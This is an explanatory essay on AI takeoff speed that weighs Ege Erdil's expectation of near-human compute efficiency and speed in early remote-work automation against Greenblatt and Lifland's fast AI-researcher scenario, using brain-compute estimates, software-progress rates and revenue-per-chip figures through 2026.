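# Will AI be much faster or smarter than people when it first automates remote work, and what would that mean for takeoff speed?

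## The disagreement and the terms it uses

Takeoff speed is how quickly AI capability, or its effect on the economy, grows once AI systems can do most of the mental work that people do now. Forecasters disagree widely about it, partly because they imagine different kinds of AI workers at the start of takeoff. Some imagine a worker that needs about as much computing power as a human brain and takes nearly as long as a person to finish an assignment. Others imagine a huge staff of AI experts, each many times faster than any human.

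Ege Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, takes the first view in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (2025). The essay is mainly about dates, and his median estimate for the full automation of remote work is about twenty years away. As part of his reasoning, he expects the AI systems that automate this work to be "on par with or worse than the human brain" at turning computing power into economic value at scale, at least initially. He also doesn't expect them to be much faster than people at "most relevant work tasks".

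Erdil acknowledges that this sounds odd, since computers have usually become far cheaper and faster than people at a task soon after they could first do it. He replies first that the gap has been shrinking for recently automated tasks, because newer models write out long stretches of reasoning before each answer or action. His second reply is Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks hard for people are often easy for machines, and vice versa. Machines should therefore have an enormous lead at tasks the brain didn't evolve to do, and that lead should shrink as automation reaches the things brains do well. His rough figures from spring 2025 fit this pattern, with computers perhaps billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, a thousand times faster at translation, and less than ten times faster at the kind of work done by Deep Research, OpenAI's tool for compiling reports from the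 web.

The slope is better evidence about the last tasks that AI will automate than about most tasks. AI will presumably still translate a thousand times faster than people when it masters the last and hardest remote job. Erdil's claim about "most relevant work tasks" therefore needs the extra assumption that most paid work is nearly as hard for AI to automate as that last job, which may well be true.

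*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation*, written mostly by AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt with Lifland as coauthor, describes a hypothetical AI company with a very different workforce. The company has 200,000 copies of an AI researcher, each as good as the best human in the field and 50 times faster. These figures are essentially those of *AI 2027*, a scenario from early 2025, and Greenblatt's own estimates are similar. He deliberately keeps the AI researchers within the human range of ability, but says the company might also be able to run a smaller number that are well beyond it. In stronger versions of this view, AI systems exceed the best human thinkers by as much as those thinkers exceed the median person.

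### Terms

Remote work is paid work that a person can do entirely through a computer, such as programming, bookkeeping or legal drafting. Erdil estimates that people earn about $20 trillion a year from it worldwide. He starts from Dingel and Neiman's estimate that jobs people can do from home account for 46% of American wages, or about $7.4 trillion a year. Scaling up by America's share of world output would give $30 trillion, which he lowers because other countries have fewer such jobs.

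Compute means computing power. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. People use it to measure both the total operations a job took and the number a machine performs each second. A common yardstick for the rate is the H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip that performs about 1e15 (a one followed by fifteen zeros) FLOP per second.

A developer first trains a model, at great expense, and then runs it to do work. Running the model is called inference, and it corresponds to paying wages because every additional hour of AI work requires more of it. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are on average a little shorter than an English word, so tokens per second is the natural measure of a model's speed. Reasoning tokens count too, so a model that writes ten thousand tokens of reasoning to produce a hundred-token answer uses time and compute for all of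 them.

### Four quantities that come apart

"Faster than a human" and "as efficient as a brain" are ambiguous. Thinking speed is how fast one copy of a model reads and writes compared with a person. Task speed is the time a person takes to finish a task divided by the time the AI takes, from start to finish, to do the same task at the same quality. Compute per unit of work is the total FLOP used to produce one acceptable result, including failed attempts. Quality is how good the result is, and it matters whether the standard is "a customer would accept it" or "the best human could not improve on it".

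In an invented example, a market analyst takes eight hours to write a report, including 40 minutes waiting for databases and slow websites. A model reads and writes 20 times faster than she does, so it cuts her 440 minutes of reading and writing to 22. The waiting still takes 40 minutes, so one attempt takes 62 minutes. Two attempts fail an automatic check of the figures and the third passes. A person then spends an hour reviewing the result. The finished report takes 246 minutes, compared with the analyst's 480, so a thinking speed 20 times hers gives a task speed only about twice hers.

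Changing the set-up moves some of these numbers and leaves others alone:

| Change to the set-up | Minutes to a finished report | Task speed |
|---|---|---|
| Three attempts in a row, then the check | 246 | 2.0 |
| Model thinks 40 times faster than the analyst | 213 | 2.3 |
| Three attempts side by side | 122 | 3.9 |
| Checker starts twelve hours late | 966 | 0.5 |

Doubling the thinking speed barely helps, because most of the remaining time is spent waiting and checking. Running the attempts in parallel helps a good deal and uses no more compute in total.

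To compare compute, suppose that the model occupies four H100s whenever it is reading or writing. Three attempts of 22 minutes on four chips use 4.4 chip-hours. If a brain has the computing power of one H100, which is roughly Erdil's figure, the analyst used eight chip-hours, so the model used a little over half as much compute as she did. A model that needed eight chips would use slightly more than she did, while still thinking 20 times faster. The hour of checking is itself remote work, so as long as a person has to do it, AI has not fully automated the job.

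The same accounting makes the two positions look less opposed. Greenblatt and Lifland suppose that an AI researcher at 50 times human speed runs on about ten H100s, or a fifth of a chip for each human-speed worker. They estimate that the human brain is equivalent to between a tenth of a chip and a whole one. They are therefore within about a factor of five of Erdil on compute per second of thought, which is close to agreement given how uncertain all these estimates are.

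Greenblatt and Erdil disagree about the value of the work that a given amount of compute can do. In Greenblatt's account, a fifth of a chip does the thinking of a world-class researcher, whose time is worth far more than an average worker's. This conflicts with Erdil's claim about economic value, even though the two nearly agree about FLOP. Speed is a separate matter, because a copy that runs 50 times faster on 50 times as many chips produces no more value per FLOP than a slow one, unless somebody will pay extra for quick results. Erdil could therefore be right about value per FLOP even in a world full of extremely fast AI workers, which only his other claim, about task speed, rules out.

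Greenblatt's figure of 50 also includes more than thinking speed. A factor of three comes from AI systems working around the clock, which leaves about 17 during working hours. Part of that 17 comes from better coordination and from sharing work in progress with weaker models that can finish some tasks sooner. A sceptic therefore can't test the figure by measuring only tokens per second.

### What "first" means

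Erdil's claim is only about how AI workers compare with people initially. Erdil accepts that there are reasons to expect AI workers to become more productive than people per FLOP in the long run, perhaps after they have automated most of the economy. One reason is that a developer can train a model once and run as many copies as the chips allow, whereas every human worker has to be educated separately. Greenblatt, in turn, concedes that the earliest AI researchers might be fewer and slower than the 200,000 he describes, because they may depend on very heavy use of inference. His figures describe the situation after costs have had some time to drop. Part of the disagreement is therefore about how long the slow and expensive phase lasts.

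The disagreement is also partly about which jobs AI learns first. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Erdil says that by full automation of remote work he means "literally everything", which Tamay Besiroglu, also interviewed, distinguishes from doing "most things". By Erdil's standard, the date of full automation depends on the remote work AI is worst at. By then, AI may have been superb at other remote jobs for years. If AI research is one of those jobs, AI systems could have spent those years improving their successors, so the system that automates the last job could be far beyond human level at nearly all the others.

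Erdil disagrees. He argues that real research is messy, and that people who picture it as writing code and reasoning about results leave out much of what makes it hard, so automating it should not be much easier than automating remote work in general. This is a reasonable point about difficulty, but it is weaker evidence about which work will be automated first, because AI companies have an unusually strong motive to start with their own research, and more data and expertise for that job than for any other.

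Price also affects the order. If a company can run a model ten times faster by paying several times more per token, it will do so wherever speed is most valuable, possibly well before AI is cheap enough for routine office work. The average speed of AI across all remote tasks would then be a poor guide to its speed in the few places that matter most for takeoff.

AI reaches full automation of remote work when it can do essentially every remote task at acceptable quality and at a price that someone would pay, even if it isn't widely used yet. A single data centre might be enough to demonstrate this. Wide use could come years later, because it requires managers who trust the results and far more chips.

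Erdil's own markers are closer to wide use. He asks when AI revenue will reach the $20 trillion that remote workers earn, and when the world's inference compute will overtake the computing power of all human brains. If AI could automate remote work years before those dates, his claim would be harder to defend, because developers would have had those years to make their systems cheaper and faster. His claim is easiest to defend if AI can't automate remote work until compute reaches that scale, which he seems to expect.

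### Takeoff in AI research and takeoff in the economy

People also use "takeoff" for two different events. In one, AI systems take over AI research inside the companies that build them, and AI progress speeds up. In the other, economic output grows many times faster than it does today. Either could happen without the other, at least for a while.

*Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion* argues for the first. It compares how fast AI software improves with how fast research effort must grow to sustain those improvements. If software improves faster than the required effort grows, which the analysis finds likely, then better AI produces better AI researchers faster than the problems get harder. The first systems able to fully automate AI development could then lead to far more advanced ones within months, even on a fixed stock of chips. The two main obstacles are that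 limited compute restricts how many experiments can run at once and that training each new generation of models could take months.

Erdil offers a testable version of this event, in which algorithmic progress accelerates tenfold for at least a few consecutive months while the stock of compute no more than doubles. He gives it about a 10% chance of happening in the decade from 2025. Greenblatt's best guess is that his imagined workforce would speed up algorithmic progress about twentyfold, which would be well above Erdil's threshold if it lasted.

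Yet Erdil finds a takeoff through broad economic acceleration quite plausible, once AI has automated much of the economy and the proceeds pay for more chips, data and everything else. Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* supports his emphasis on the wider economy, estimating that capital deepening, meaning more equipment per worker, accounts for about half of productivity growth and private research and development for about a tenth.

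A middle case is a feedback loop in which AI improves chip technology. *Will explosive growth stem primarily from AI R&D* describes it alongside the software loop and a "full stack" loop, which also includes chip manufacturing and general investment. The paper places Erdil's view closest to the full stack loop, but still concludes that automated AI research is more likely than not to be the main source of explosive growth. Whether such research will run without people is now debated. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) describes AI systems as increasingly integral to the research pipeline at leading AI companies, and reports that some observers see this as a sign that full automation is coming.

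Takeoff in research depends mostly on the speed and ability of each AI worker, because a company could run many of them under either view. A company that used a fifth of its million H100s for AI researchers could run 200,000 of them, even if each needed a whole chip to work at human speed, which is roughly Erdil's estimate. Greenblatt's picture of an ordinary frontier AI company has 4,000 employees. It is far from obvious that 200,000 average researchers working at human speed could transform the field. Much of research is sequential, since each result affects what to try next, and adding researchers does not shorten that sequence the way faster thinking might.

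Takeoff in the economy, by contrast, depends more on how much compute each unit of ordinary work requires than on how fast or smart each copy is. Someone with ten million invoices to process has little use for one brilliant copy running at 50 times human speed, because ten thousand slow copies would do just as well. If an AI worker needs as much compute as a brain, growth is limited by how quickly chip factories and power stations can be built. If it needs a hundredth as much, the same chips can do the work of a hundred times as many people.

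## How much computing power AI needs to replace a worker

No AI system can yet do every remote job, so nobody can measure how much compute that would take. Forecasters instead start from estimates of the computing power of the human brain, which already does this work.

### What a brain computes

An estimate of the brain's computing power in FLOP describes the arithmetic a computer would need to do what the brain does, since brains don't do decimal arithmetic themselves. The usual method counts signals at synapses, the junctions where one nerve cell passes a signal to another. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications*, Erdil (2024) uses round numbers of about 100 trillion synapses (1e14), each firing between 1 and 100 times a second. He treats each firing as roughly one multiplication and addition, which he counts as a single operation. Multiplying gives 1e14 to 1e16 FLOP per second, and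 an H100 GPU is in the middle of that range at 1e15.

The fullest treatment is Carlsmith's *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020). Carlsmith, a philosopher, consulted more than 30 experts. He allows for more synapses than Erdil, up to 1e15, but much lower firing rates, between 0.1 and 1 per second, mainly because faster firing would take too much energy. By one calculation he relies on, an average of just 1.8 signals per second from each nerve cell would use more energy than the whole brain normally consumes, so Erdil's upper figure of 100 per second looks far too high. Carlsmith's inputs give 1e13 to 1e15 signals per second, or 1e13 to 1e15 FLOP per second at one operation per signal.

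Carlsmith widens the range to between 1e13 and 1e17 FLOP per second, because counting one operation per signal leaves out a lot. A signal's effect on the receiving cell rises and fades over several milliseconds, and one researcher budgets 40 operations for that alone. The count also leaves out the processing that determines when a cell fires, and the changes in synapses as the brain learns. Carlsmith concludes that, with the right software, 1e15 FLOP per second would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's performance. He puts the chance that it would take more than 1e21 at less than 10%.

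Carlsmith estimates how much compute would be enough, which may be more than the minimum needed. He compares his method to studying an old steel bridge to learn how many bricks a new one would take. You might become confident that 100,000 bricks would be enough without learning whether 20,000 would. *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* also treats the brain's computation as an upper bound, and adjusts Carlsmith's figures modestly downward. But the bound applies only if the software is good, and the first AI system able to do a job could easily use far more compute than the job requires.

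Later work has not narrowed the range much. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's 1e15. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) gives a range of 1e15 to 1e17 from the literature, uses 1e16, and says the question has "no canonical answer". *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) gives a much higher estimate, 8.6e16 to 1.7e18 by one method and 6.2e18 by another. The first method assumes that every nerve cell fires as fast as it physically can, 1,000 to 2,000 times a second. That may describe the brain's peak capacity, but the brain doesn't have enough energy to work that way in normal use.

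More fundamentally, neuroscientists don't know which parts of the brain's activity matter. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) write in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* that researchers haven't resolved which biological details a faithful copy would need. They also find that memory and the connections between chips, rather than raw processing power, now limit simulations of mammal-sized brains. Carlsmith, however, assumes the computer has all the memory and bandwidth it needs. So although 1e15 is a sensible central guess, it could easily be off by a factor of ten in either direction, and a factor of a hundred wouldn't be shocking.

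### Erdil's calculation

Erdil uses the 1e15 figure to estimate when AI could take over from human workers. If the price of computing keeps falling at its present rate, he expects a dollar to buy about 3e20 FLOP in twenty years. Spending $10 trillion a year, an amount he calls generous, would then buy 3e33 FLOP a year, or roughly 1e26 FLOP per second. That is about twelve times the combined 8e24 FLOP per second of eight billion brains at 1e15 each, a ratio he rounds to ten.

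At the end of 2024, according to Erdil, all of Nvidia's data-centre chips together performed about 4e21 FLOP per second, equal to four million brains. To reach 1e26 in twenty years, that total would have to grow by about 66% a year. The table shows when total compute would match all human brains if it grew at that rate or doubled every year, assuming that all of it goes to inference.

| Compute per AI worker | Total needed (FLOP per second) | Year at 66% growth | Year if compute doubles annually |
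|---|---|---|---|
| A tenth of a brain | 8e23 | 2035 | 2032 |
| One brain | 8e24 | 2040 | 2035 |
| Ten brains | 8e25 | 2044 | 2039 |

Each tenfold change in the computing power needed to replace a worker moves the date by about four and a half years on the slower path and a little over three years on the faster one. Erdil's figure of twenty years therefore allows for AI to be about ten times less efficient than a brain. If AI were exactly as efficient as a brain, the crossing would come around 2040.

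AI could start out even less efficient. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, takes Carlsmith's figure but raises it for the hardest tasks, on the grounds that the brain is highly efficient. Its estimate is 1e24 FLOP per year, or about thirty H100s running continuously, with a hundredfold uncertainty in either direction. If every AI worker needed that much, the crossing would be delayed to about 2046 on the slower path, a surprisingly small shift given how uncertain the inputs are.

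The choice of whose brains to count matters more. Erdil assumes that AI will initially need at least as much inference compute as the people who now do remote work, but he compares AI with all the brains in the world, including those of children, farmers and people who are asleep. If 500 million people each do remote work for 2,000 hours a year, an average of about 114 million are working at any moment, and their brains perform about 1.1e23 FLOP per second. That is less than 30 times the compute of Nvidia's chips at the end of 2024, compared with 2,000 times for all human brains. On the slower path, the world would have enough compute to match these workers in 2031, or around the start of 2033 if half the chips were used for training and other things.

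The 500 million figure is a guess, but doubling it would delay the date by less than a year and a half. Erdil could reply that he is estimating when AI work will become more important to the economy than human work, rather than when full automation will arrive, and that all human brains are the better comparison for that. Neither calculation shows when a developer will know how to build the system.

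### Does slow learning mean expensive work?

Erdil expects parity or worse partly because models are less *sample efficient* than people, meaning they learn less from each example. He is right about sample efficiency. *Hostages* (2026) puts the training data of the largest models at about 1e13 words or tokens, while a person meets perhaps 1e8 to 1e9 words by adulthood. This gap of ten thousand to a hundred thousand times somewhat exaggerates the human advantage, because children also learn by seeing and touching things, and because no one person learns law, organic chemistry and forty languages. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) still counts sample-efficient learning among people's decisive advantages, even though it describes AI overtaking experts on a growing number of well-defined tasks.

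Erdil also concludes that the brain must have better algorithms than leading AI models for many tasks. A person has lived for about a billion seconds by age 30, so at 1e14 to 1e16 FLOP per second, the brain has used 1e23 to 1e25 FLOP to learn what it knows. Leading models are trained with at least as much compute and far more data, yet people still beat them at those tasks.

That's a good argument about learning, but a much weaker one about the compute needed to use what has already been learned, because training and use can require very different amounts. Carlsmith gives the example of an image classifier that took about 1e19 FLOP to train but needs only 1e10 to label a picture. He also mentions AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, which trained on about five million games. A person who played ten games a day for fifty years would play fewer than 200,000. The program was a very inefficient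 learner, but this doesn't affect how much compute it needs to choose a move.

Reading is a more relevant test. Erdil himself notes that many language models can read 50,000 words in ten seconds and then answer complex questions about them with reasonable accuracy. A person who reads four words a second needs about three and a half hours, which comes to 1.25e19 FLOP if the brain performs 1e15 FLOP per second. According to *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think*, written when the H100 was Nvidia's latest AI chip, a leading model needed 1e11 to 1e12 FLOP per token. The text is about 65,000 tokens long, so the model would need 6.5e15 to 6.5e16 FLOP to read it. That is roughly 200 to 2,000 times less compute than the person uses, although the model needed far more text to learn to read.

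The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the person may understand the text better and the brain's total includes other tasks, such as maintaining posture and monitoring sounds. Still, the gap is large enough to show that an AI that learns inefficiently can do its work with little computing power.

Today's models may need little computing power to run partly because they learned from so much data. The largest have 1e11 to 1e12 parameters, the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned. Parameters are often compared to synapses, and the brain has at least a hundred times as many of those. A developer can often train a small model on a lot of text instead of a large model on less, and the small model then needs less computing power each time it runs. Erdil suggests that the brain's advantage may come from the opposite approach, a very large network that learns from little data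 and leaves most of its connections idle at any moment.

His argument is stronger for work with few examples to learn from. A developer might then need a larger model, which learns more from each example but takes more computing power to run. Or the model might need long reasoning and repeated attempts to make up for what it hasn't learned. A human assistant who hears once that a client hates phone calls will remember it, but a model that can't learn on the job has to process a note about it every time, along with thousands of other notes.

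A model would have to process a lot of tokens to use as much compute as a brain. A brain performs about 2.9e19 FLOP in an eight-hour day. At 1e12 FLOP per token, a model could process 29 million tokens before using that much compute. But a chip often waits for data from memory while a model writes. If it achieved only a tenth of its rated speed, the model could process about three million tokens in the time the chip would need to perform 2.9e19 FLOP at full speed. An agent that keeps rereading long files and retrying failed steps could get through that many. So a model could quite possibly match a brain's compute use on messy work, but poor sample efficiency doesn't show that it would on remote work in general.

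### The same number in a fast takeoff

Greenblatt and Lifland also end up near parity, although they expect a much faster takeoff. They derive their figure of a fifth of an H100 per human-speed researcher, or 2e14 FLOP per second, from assumptions rather than measurements. They assume that the company has ten million H100s and uses 20% of them, or two million, to run AI researchers, who together do as much as ten million researchers at human speed.

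Greenblatt calls this "comparable to humans". But he imagines that the model took about 1e28 FLOP to train, at least ten thousand times the 1e23 to 1e24 FLOP a human uses in a lifetime. He thinks models that take this much compute to train but relatively little to run fit the history of AI, though he doesn't consider the matter clear-cut. A fast-takeoff scenario is therefore consistent with everything Erdil says about inefficient learning.

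The two forecasts of total compute don't conflict much either. One of Greenblatt's predictions is conditional on such AI researchers arriving before 2032. By the end of 2031, the slower path above would give the world about 140 million H100-equivalents, and the company in his scenario needs ten million. An AI company could therefore have the whole workforce he describes years before the world's chips matched the combined computing power of all human brains.

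If Greenblatt is right about the speed, ability and timing of AI researchers, research could speed up dramatically even if AI systems are no more efficient than brains. The main dispute is therefore not about whether AI needs as much computing power as a brain to do one person's work at human speed.

### How long parity would last

Erdil's claim is about the first systems to do the work, so it matters how quickly later ones come to need less compute. Epoch AI has reviewed estimates of *software progress*, the yearly fall in the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. They range from 1.1 times to 300 times a year. Several analyses of software takeoff use 3 times. A fit to models released between 2023 and 2025 gives 16 to 60 times, depending on how one averages the results. The review's best guess is 10 times, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50.

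Suppose for now that the compute needed to run a model falls at the same rate. An AI that initially needs ten times as much compute as a person would need the same amount as a person after about two years if its requirement fell threefold each year, one year if it fell tenfold, and just under seven months if it fell sixtyfold. After the same period again, it would need a tenth as much as a person. Its requirement would therefore stay within a factor of ten of a person's for about one to four years, depending on the rate.

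But these estimates are for training compute, and running costs can change differently. For example, Alibaba released two Qwen models seven and a half months apart. The newer one took about a tenth as much compute to train and scored higher on most tests, but it was more expensive to use because it cost about the same per token and wrote far more tokens in each answer. The developers had in effect moved some of the computation from training to running. Gundlach and colleagues estimated in 2025 that better algorithms reduce the price of a given benchmark score only about threefold a year, after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware. This slower rate is probably the better guide to how long parity will last.

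Some of the measured progress may also not carry over to whole jobs. Developers can tune models to benchmarks, so scores may improve faster than the ability to do useful work. Epoch AI argues that much of the progress comes from better data, often aimed at particular tasks, rather than from better algorithms. Such data is easier to produce for a maths problem with a known answer than for a supplier negotiation whose outcome takes months to become clear.

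Another caveat is that some efficiency gains may depend on scale. Epoch AI describes an experiment comparing the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with an older design. The transformer was 6.3 times more efficient in training runs of 1e15 FLOP and 26 times more efficient in runs of 3e16. If other gains also grow with scale, part of the progress that seems to come from new ideas comes from building bigger models, and it would slow down if compute stopped growing. The evidence is thin because the experiment used very small models and extrapolated across five orders of magnitude to reach its conclusions about large ones.

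Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the output of a larger one, is another source of progress. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's performance while using about 3% of its training compute. Distillation inflates estimates of how fast the frontier moves, but it is also a reason to expect the period of parity to be short. Once a system that needs a lot of compute can do a job, it can produce examples for training systems that need less, even if the job previously had hardly any usable data.

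When a job includes different kinds of task, the compute an AI needs to do it will fall at close to the rate of the kind that improves most slowly. Suppose that an AI needs ten times as much compute as a person for a whole job, and that half of it goes to tasks that resemble benchmarks. If the compute for those tasks falls sixtyfold a year while the rest falls threefold, the AI will need about as much compute as a person after eighteen months. By then, the tasks that resemble benchmarks will use hardly any of it.

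Developers may also use their gains to make AI workers more capable, rather than to reduce the compute each one needs. Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* speculates that one plausible use of a tenfold gain in effective compute (actual compute multiplied by software efficiency) is to run three times as many copies at 1.25 times the speed, with each copy also much more capable. If the whole gain came from software, compute per human-speed worker would fall by a factor of less than four. If software efficiency tripled each year, a system that initially needed ten times as much compute as a person would then take about three and a half years to reach par, though its workers would also be considerably more capable by then.

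This is also the best way to make sense of Erdil's assumption that AI will still be near parity in twenty years. If the compute needed for a fixed task fell even threefold a year, it would fall more than ten-million-fold in fifteen years. Parity could last that long only if AI kept moving on to harder tasks that needed enough extra compute to offset the decline. Easier tasks would meanwhile come to need very little compute. If AI matched a person's compute use on ordinary office work five years before it mastered the last remote job, it would need about 240 times less compute than a person for the office work by the time it mastered that job.

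## What AI earns and costs per chip

Erdil also compares AI with human workers by revenue, because counting operations can't show what an AI worker's output is worth. In April 2025, he estimated the world's data-centre compute in the low millions of H100-equivalents and the AI industry's revenue in the low tens of billions of dollars a year. That comes to roughly $10,000 a year per H100-equivalent, not far from world output per person, which is about $14,000. Since he treats an H100 as equal to one brain, he concludes that AI isn't orders of magnitude more productive than a typical worker for the same compute.

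He accepts that AI workers have advantages. A company could, for example, save its limited compute for replacing its most productive staff. But he argues that models already have such advantages, and that revenue per chip has stayed about the same since ChatGPT came out in late 2022, even though models have become far more capable. Revenue has grown only through adding chips. He expects no dramatic rise in revenue per chip until AI has automated much of the economy, and says a fall by 2030 wouldn't surprise him.

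Revenue per chip wasn't rising in later data either. Epoch AI found that the combined revenue of leading AI companies grew a little over ninefold across 2023 and 2024. Its quarterly chip sales estimates add up to about 0.3 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2022 and 6.9 million by the end of 2024. The estimates leave out chips sold before 2022, but even if the stock at the end of 2022 was twice as large, it grew about twelvefold over the two years.

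The $10,000 figure is less certain. About five million of those H100-equivalents were probably running at the end of 2024, so $30 billion of revenue would give only $6,000 each. The test makes AI look much less productive than people if output is measured by the hour. A chip can run all 8,760 hours of the year, so $10,000 a year is about $1.14 an hour, while the world's workers produce roughly $15 per hour worked.

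### Why revenue follows the price of compute

The test is flawed because revenue per chip depends heavily on what chips cost to rent. At $2 an hour, a typical price when Erdil was writing, an H100 costs about $17,500 a year, whatever it is used for. If AI companies could charge customers $100,000 a year for the output of one H100, rivals would rent more chips and undercut them, which would push revenue towards cost and leave customers with most of the extra value.

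Suppose that a software company rents 1,000 chip-hours at $2 each, and uses them as follows:

| Use | Chip-hours | Value per chip-hour | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding a bug that is holding up a product launch | 10 | $500 | $5,000 |
| Writing routine tests | 90 | $20 | $1,800 |
| Sorting old customer emails | 900 | $2.10 | $1,890 |

The work is worth $8,690 in total, or $8.69 per chip-hour on average. The company pays $2,000 in rent, so it gains $6,690, which economists call the buyer's surplus. The value of its least valuable use of the chips, sorting emails, is called the marginal value and is barely more than the rent. Revenue per chip tracks this marginal value, not the average.

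If a better model made the bug search ten times as valuable, the total would rise to $53,690, but revenue per chip-hour would still be $2. If the rent rose to $2.60, the company would stop sorting emails, and revenue per chip-hour would rise by 30% without any improvement in AI.

Erdil's own example of arithmetic also shows that the price of software is a poor guide to how much better it is than a person. Computers may do sums billions of times faster than people, but a spreadsheet costs far less than the wages of a billion clerks. The same is true of a code editor that completes a line while the programmer is typing. It is useful because the suggestion arrives almost instantly, which no person could manage at any wage, but its price doesn't tell us much about the size of that advantage.

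Still, a rent of $2 an hour is good evidence that an extra H100 can't yet replace a $30-an-hour worker across much of the economy. If it could, employers would want far more chips than exist, and they would bid the rent up towards $30 an hour, or about $263,000 a year. The value of an extra chip is relevant to Erdil's claim, which is about turning compute into value "at scale".

It is much weaker evidence about the first AI able to do all remote work. Rents could jump just as such systems arrived, so a flat ratio beforehand wouldn't rule out a large jump. High rents also wouldn't prove that AI was inefficient. If a tenth of a chip could replace a worker paid $30 an hour, employers might pay up to $300 an hour to rent a whole chip. AI labour would then cost nearly as much as human labour while using a tenth of a brain's compute.

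### The calculation in 2026

Much better figures now exist for how many chips each company uses. The table below takes chip counts for 2024 and 2025 from Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) and the accompanying *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). These sources compare chips by their 8-bit speed, whereas Erdil used 16-bit speed, but this makes little difference because most chips run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16.

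*OpenAI's ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (Sherwood News, 2026) gives OpenAI's annualised revenue for 2024 and 2025. Anthropic's annualised revenue was $9 billion at the end of 2025, after growing about tenfold that year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). All these figures are run rates, meaning recent revenue scaled up to a full year.

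The 2026 revenue figures come from unconfirmed press reports. Reuters cited a single source for Anthropic's run rate of more than $65 billion at the end of July (*Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says*, August 2026). The Business Times reported a run rate of more than $40 billion for OpenAI (*ChatGPT maker OpenAI's revenue run rate tops US$40 billion ahead of IPO*, August 2026). Axios then cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's annual recurring revenue close to $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, September 2026). A jump that large in seven weeks is hard to believe, and the two OpenAI figures may not measure the same thing.

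The 2026 chip counts are extrapolations based on the assumption that compute is growing fourfold this year at OpenAI, as Epoch AI suggests, and four- to sixfold at Anthropic. The Anthropic range reflects forecasts that its power capacity will roughly quadruple while its chips also become more efficient.

| Company and date | Annualised revenue | H100-equivalents used | Revenue per H100-equivalent |
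|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, end of 2024 | $6 billion | 0.39 million | $15,500 |
| OpenAI, end of 2025 | $20 billion | 1.74 million | $11,500 |
| OpenAI, August–September 2026 | $40–70 billion, unconfirmed | 4.1–4.9 million, extrapolated | $10,000–14,000 |
| Anthropic, end of 2024 | about $0.9 billion | 0.21 million | $4,300 |
| Anthropic, end of 2025 | $9 billion | 1.19 million | $7,600 |
| Anthropic, end of July 2026 | $65 billion, unconfirmed | 2.7–3.4 million, extrapolated | $19,000–24,000 |

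Anthropic's revenue per chip has roughly tripled since the end of 2025, while OpenAI's has changed little. For the two companies together, revenue per chip has risen from about $9,900 to between $14,000 and $18,000. Anthropic may have had from 0.84 to 1.72 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, which widens the range for its 2026 revenue per chip to between $13,000 and $34,000. But an error in the starting count would affect both years equally, so it wouldn't remove the increase.

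Spending figures support the same conclusion and don't require a chip count. In 2025, Anthropic had revenue of $4.5 billion and spent $6.8 billion on cloud compute, or about 66 cents of revenue for each dollar spent on compute. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic's compute bill was on course to reach about $6 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or $24 billion a year, while its revenue was approaching $45 billion a year by May. At those rates, revenue would be nearly $1.90 for each dollar spent on compute.

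This increase is larger than one would expect from Erdil's argument, since AI has not automated much of the economy. But it is far smaller than the increase of several orders of magnitude that would show AI workers to be vastly more productive than people. Some of it may also have little to do with how productive each AI worker is.

One possibility is that Anthropic has moved chips from research to serving customers. Chips used to train models or run experiments bring in no revenue until later, and most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went on research and training. If the share of chips serving customers rose from 40% to 70%, and each of them brought in the same revenue as before, average revenue per chip across all its chips would rise by 75%.

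Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about half of its compute for research and half for inference in 2025. Counting only the inference half doubles that year's revenue per chip to about $23,000. This higher figure is better for comparing AI with a worker's wages, and the lower one is better for judging whether the business is profitable. Even the higher figure understates the value of the work, because many of OpenAI's roughly one billion users pay nothing.

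A company could also earn more per chip without raising its prices, because each chip can do more work. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Each H100-equivalent can therefore do about 1.8 times as much of this work as a year earlier.

The industry as a whole is harder to measure. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world's AI compute, but they rent much of it out, so who uses a chip matters more than who owns it. The five developers with the most compute probably used less than half of the total at the end of 2025. Social media companies use many of the remaining chips to choose which posts and ads to show. This earns a lot of money, but few people count it as AI revenue.

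Between 12 and 16 million H100-equivalents were probably running at the end of 2025. If that number has grown 2.6-fold a year, it reached 25 to 33 million by the end of September 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic together had annual revenue of about $105 billion to $135 billion, and Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts the AI revenue of China's six leading firms at about a tenth of that. Dividing the combined revenue by the number of H100-equivalents gives $3,500 to $5,900 a year for each, roughly double the figure calculated the same way for the end of 2025.

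This is a minimum, because it leaves out what Google, Microsoft and many smaller companies earn from AI. Total revenue would have to be $250 billion to $330 billion a year for the ratio to reach Erdil's $10,000. So the industry's ratio has probably risen since late 2025, but it isn't clear that it exceeds the level he gave for early 2025.

Rents may be the better thing to watch. The price of renting an H100 for a year fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 in 2024, as expected for an ageing product. But in 2026, Epoch AI describes chip-hour prices rising about 30%, which would take a $2 rent to $2.60, or about $22,800 a year. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply.

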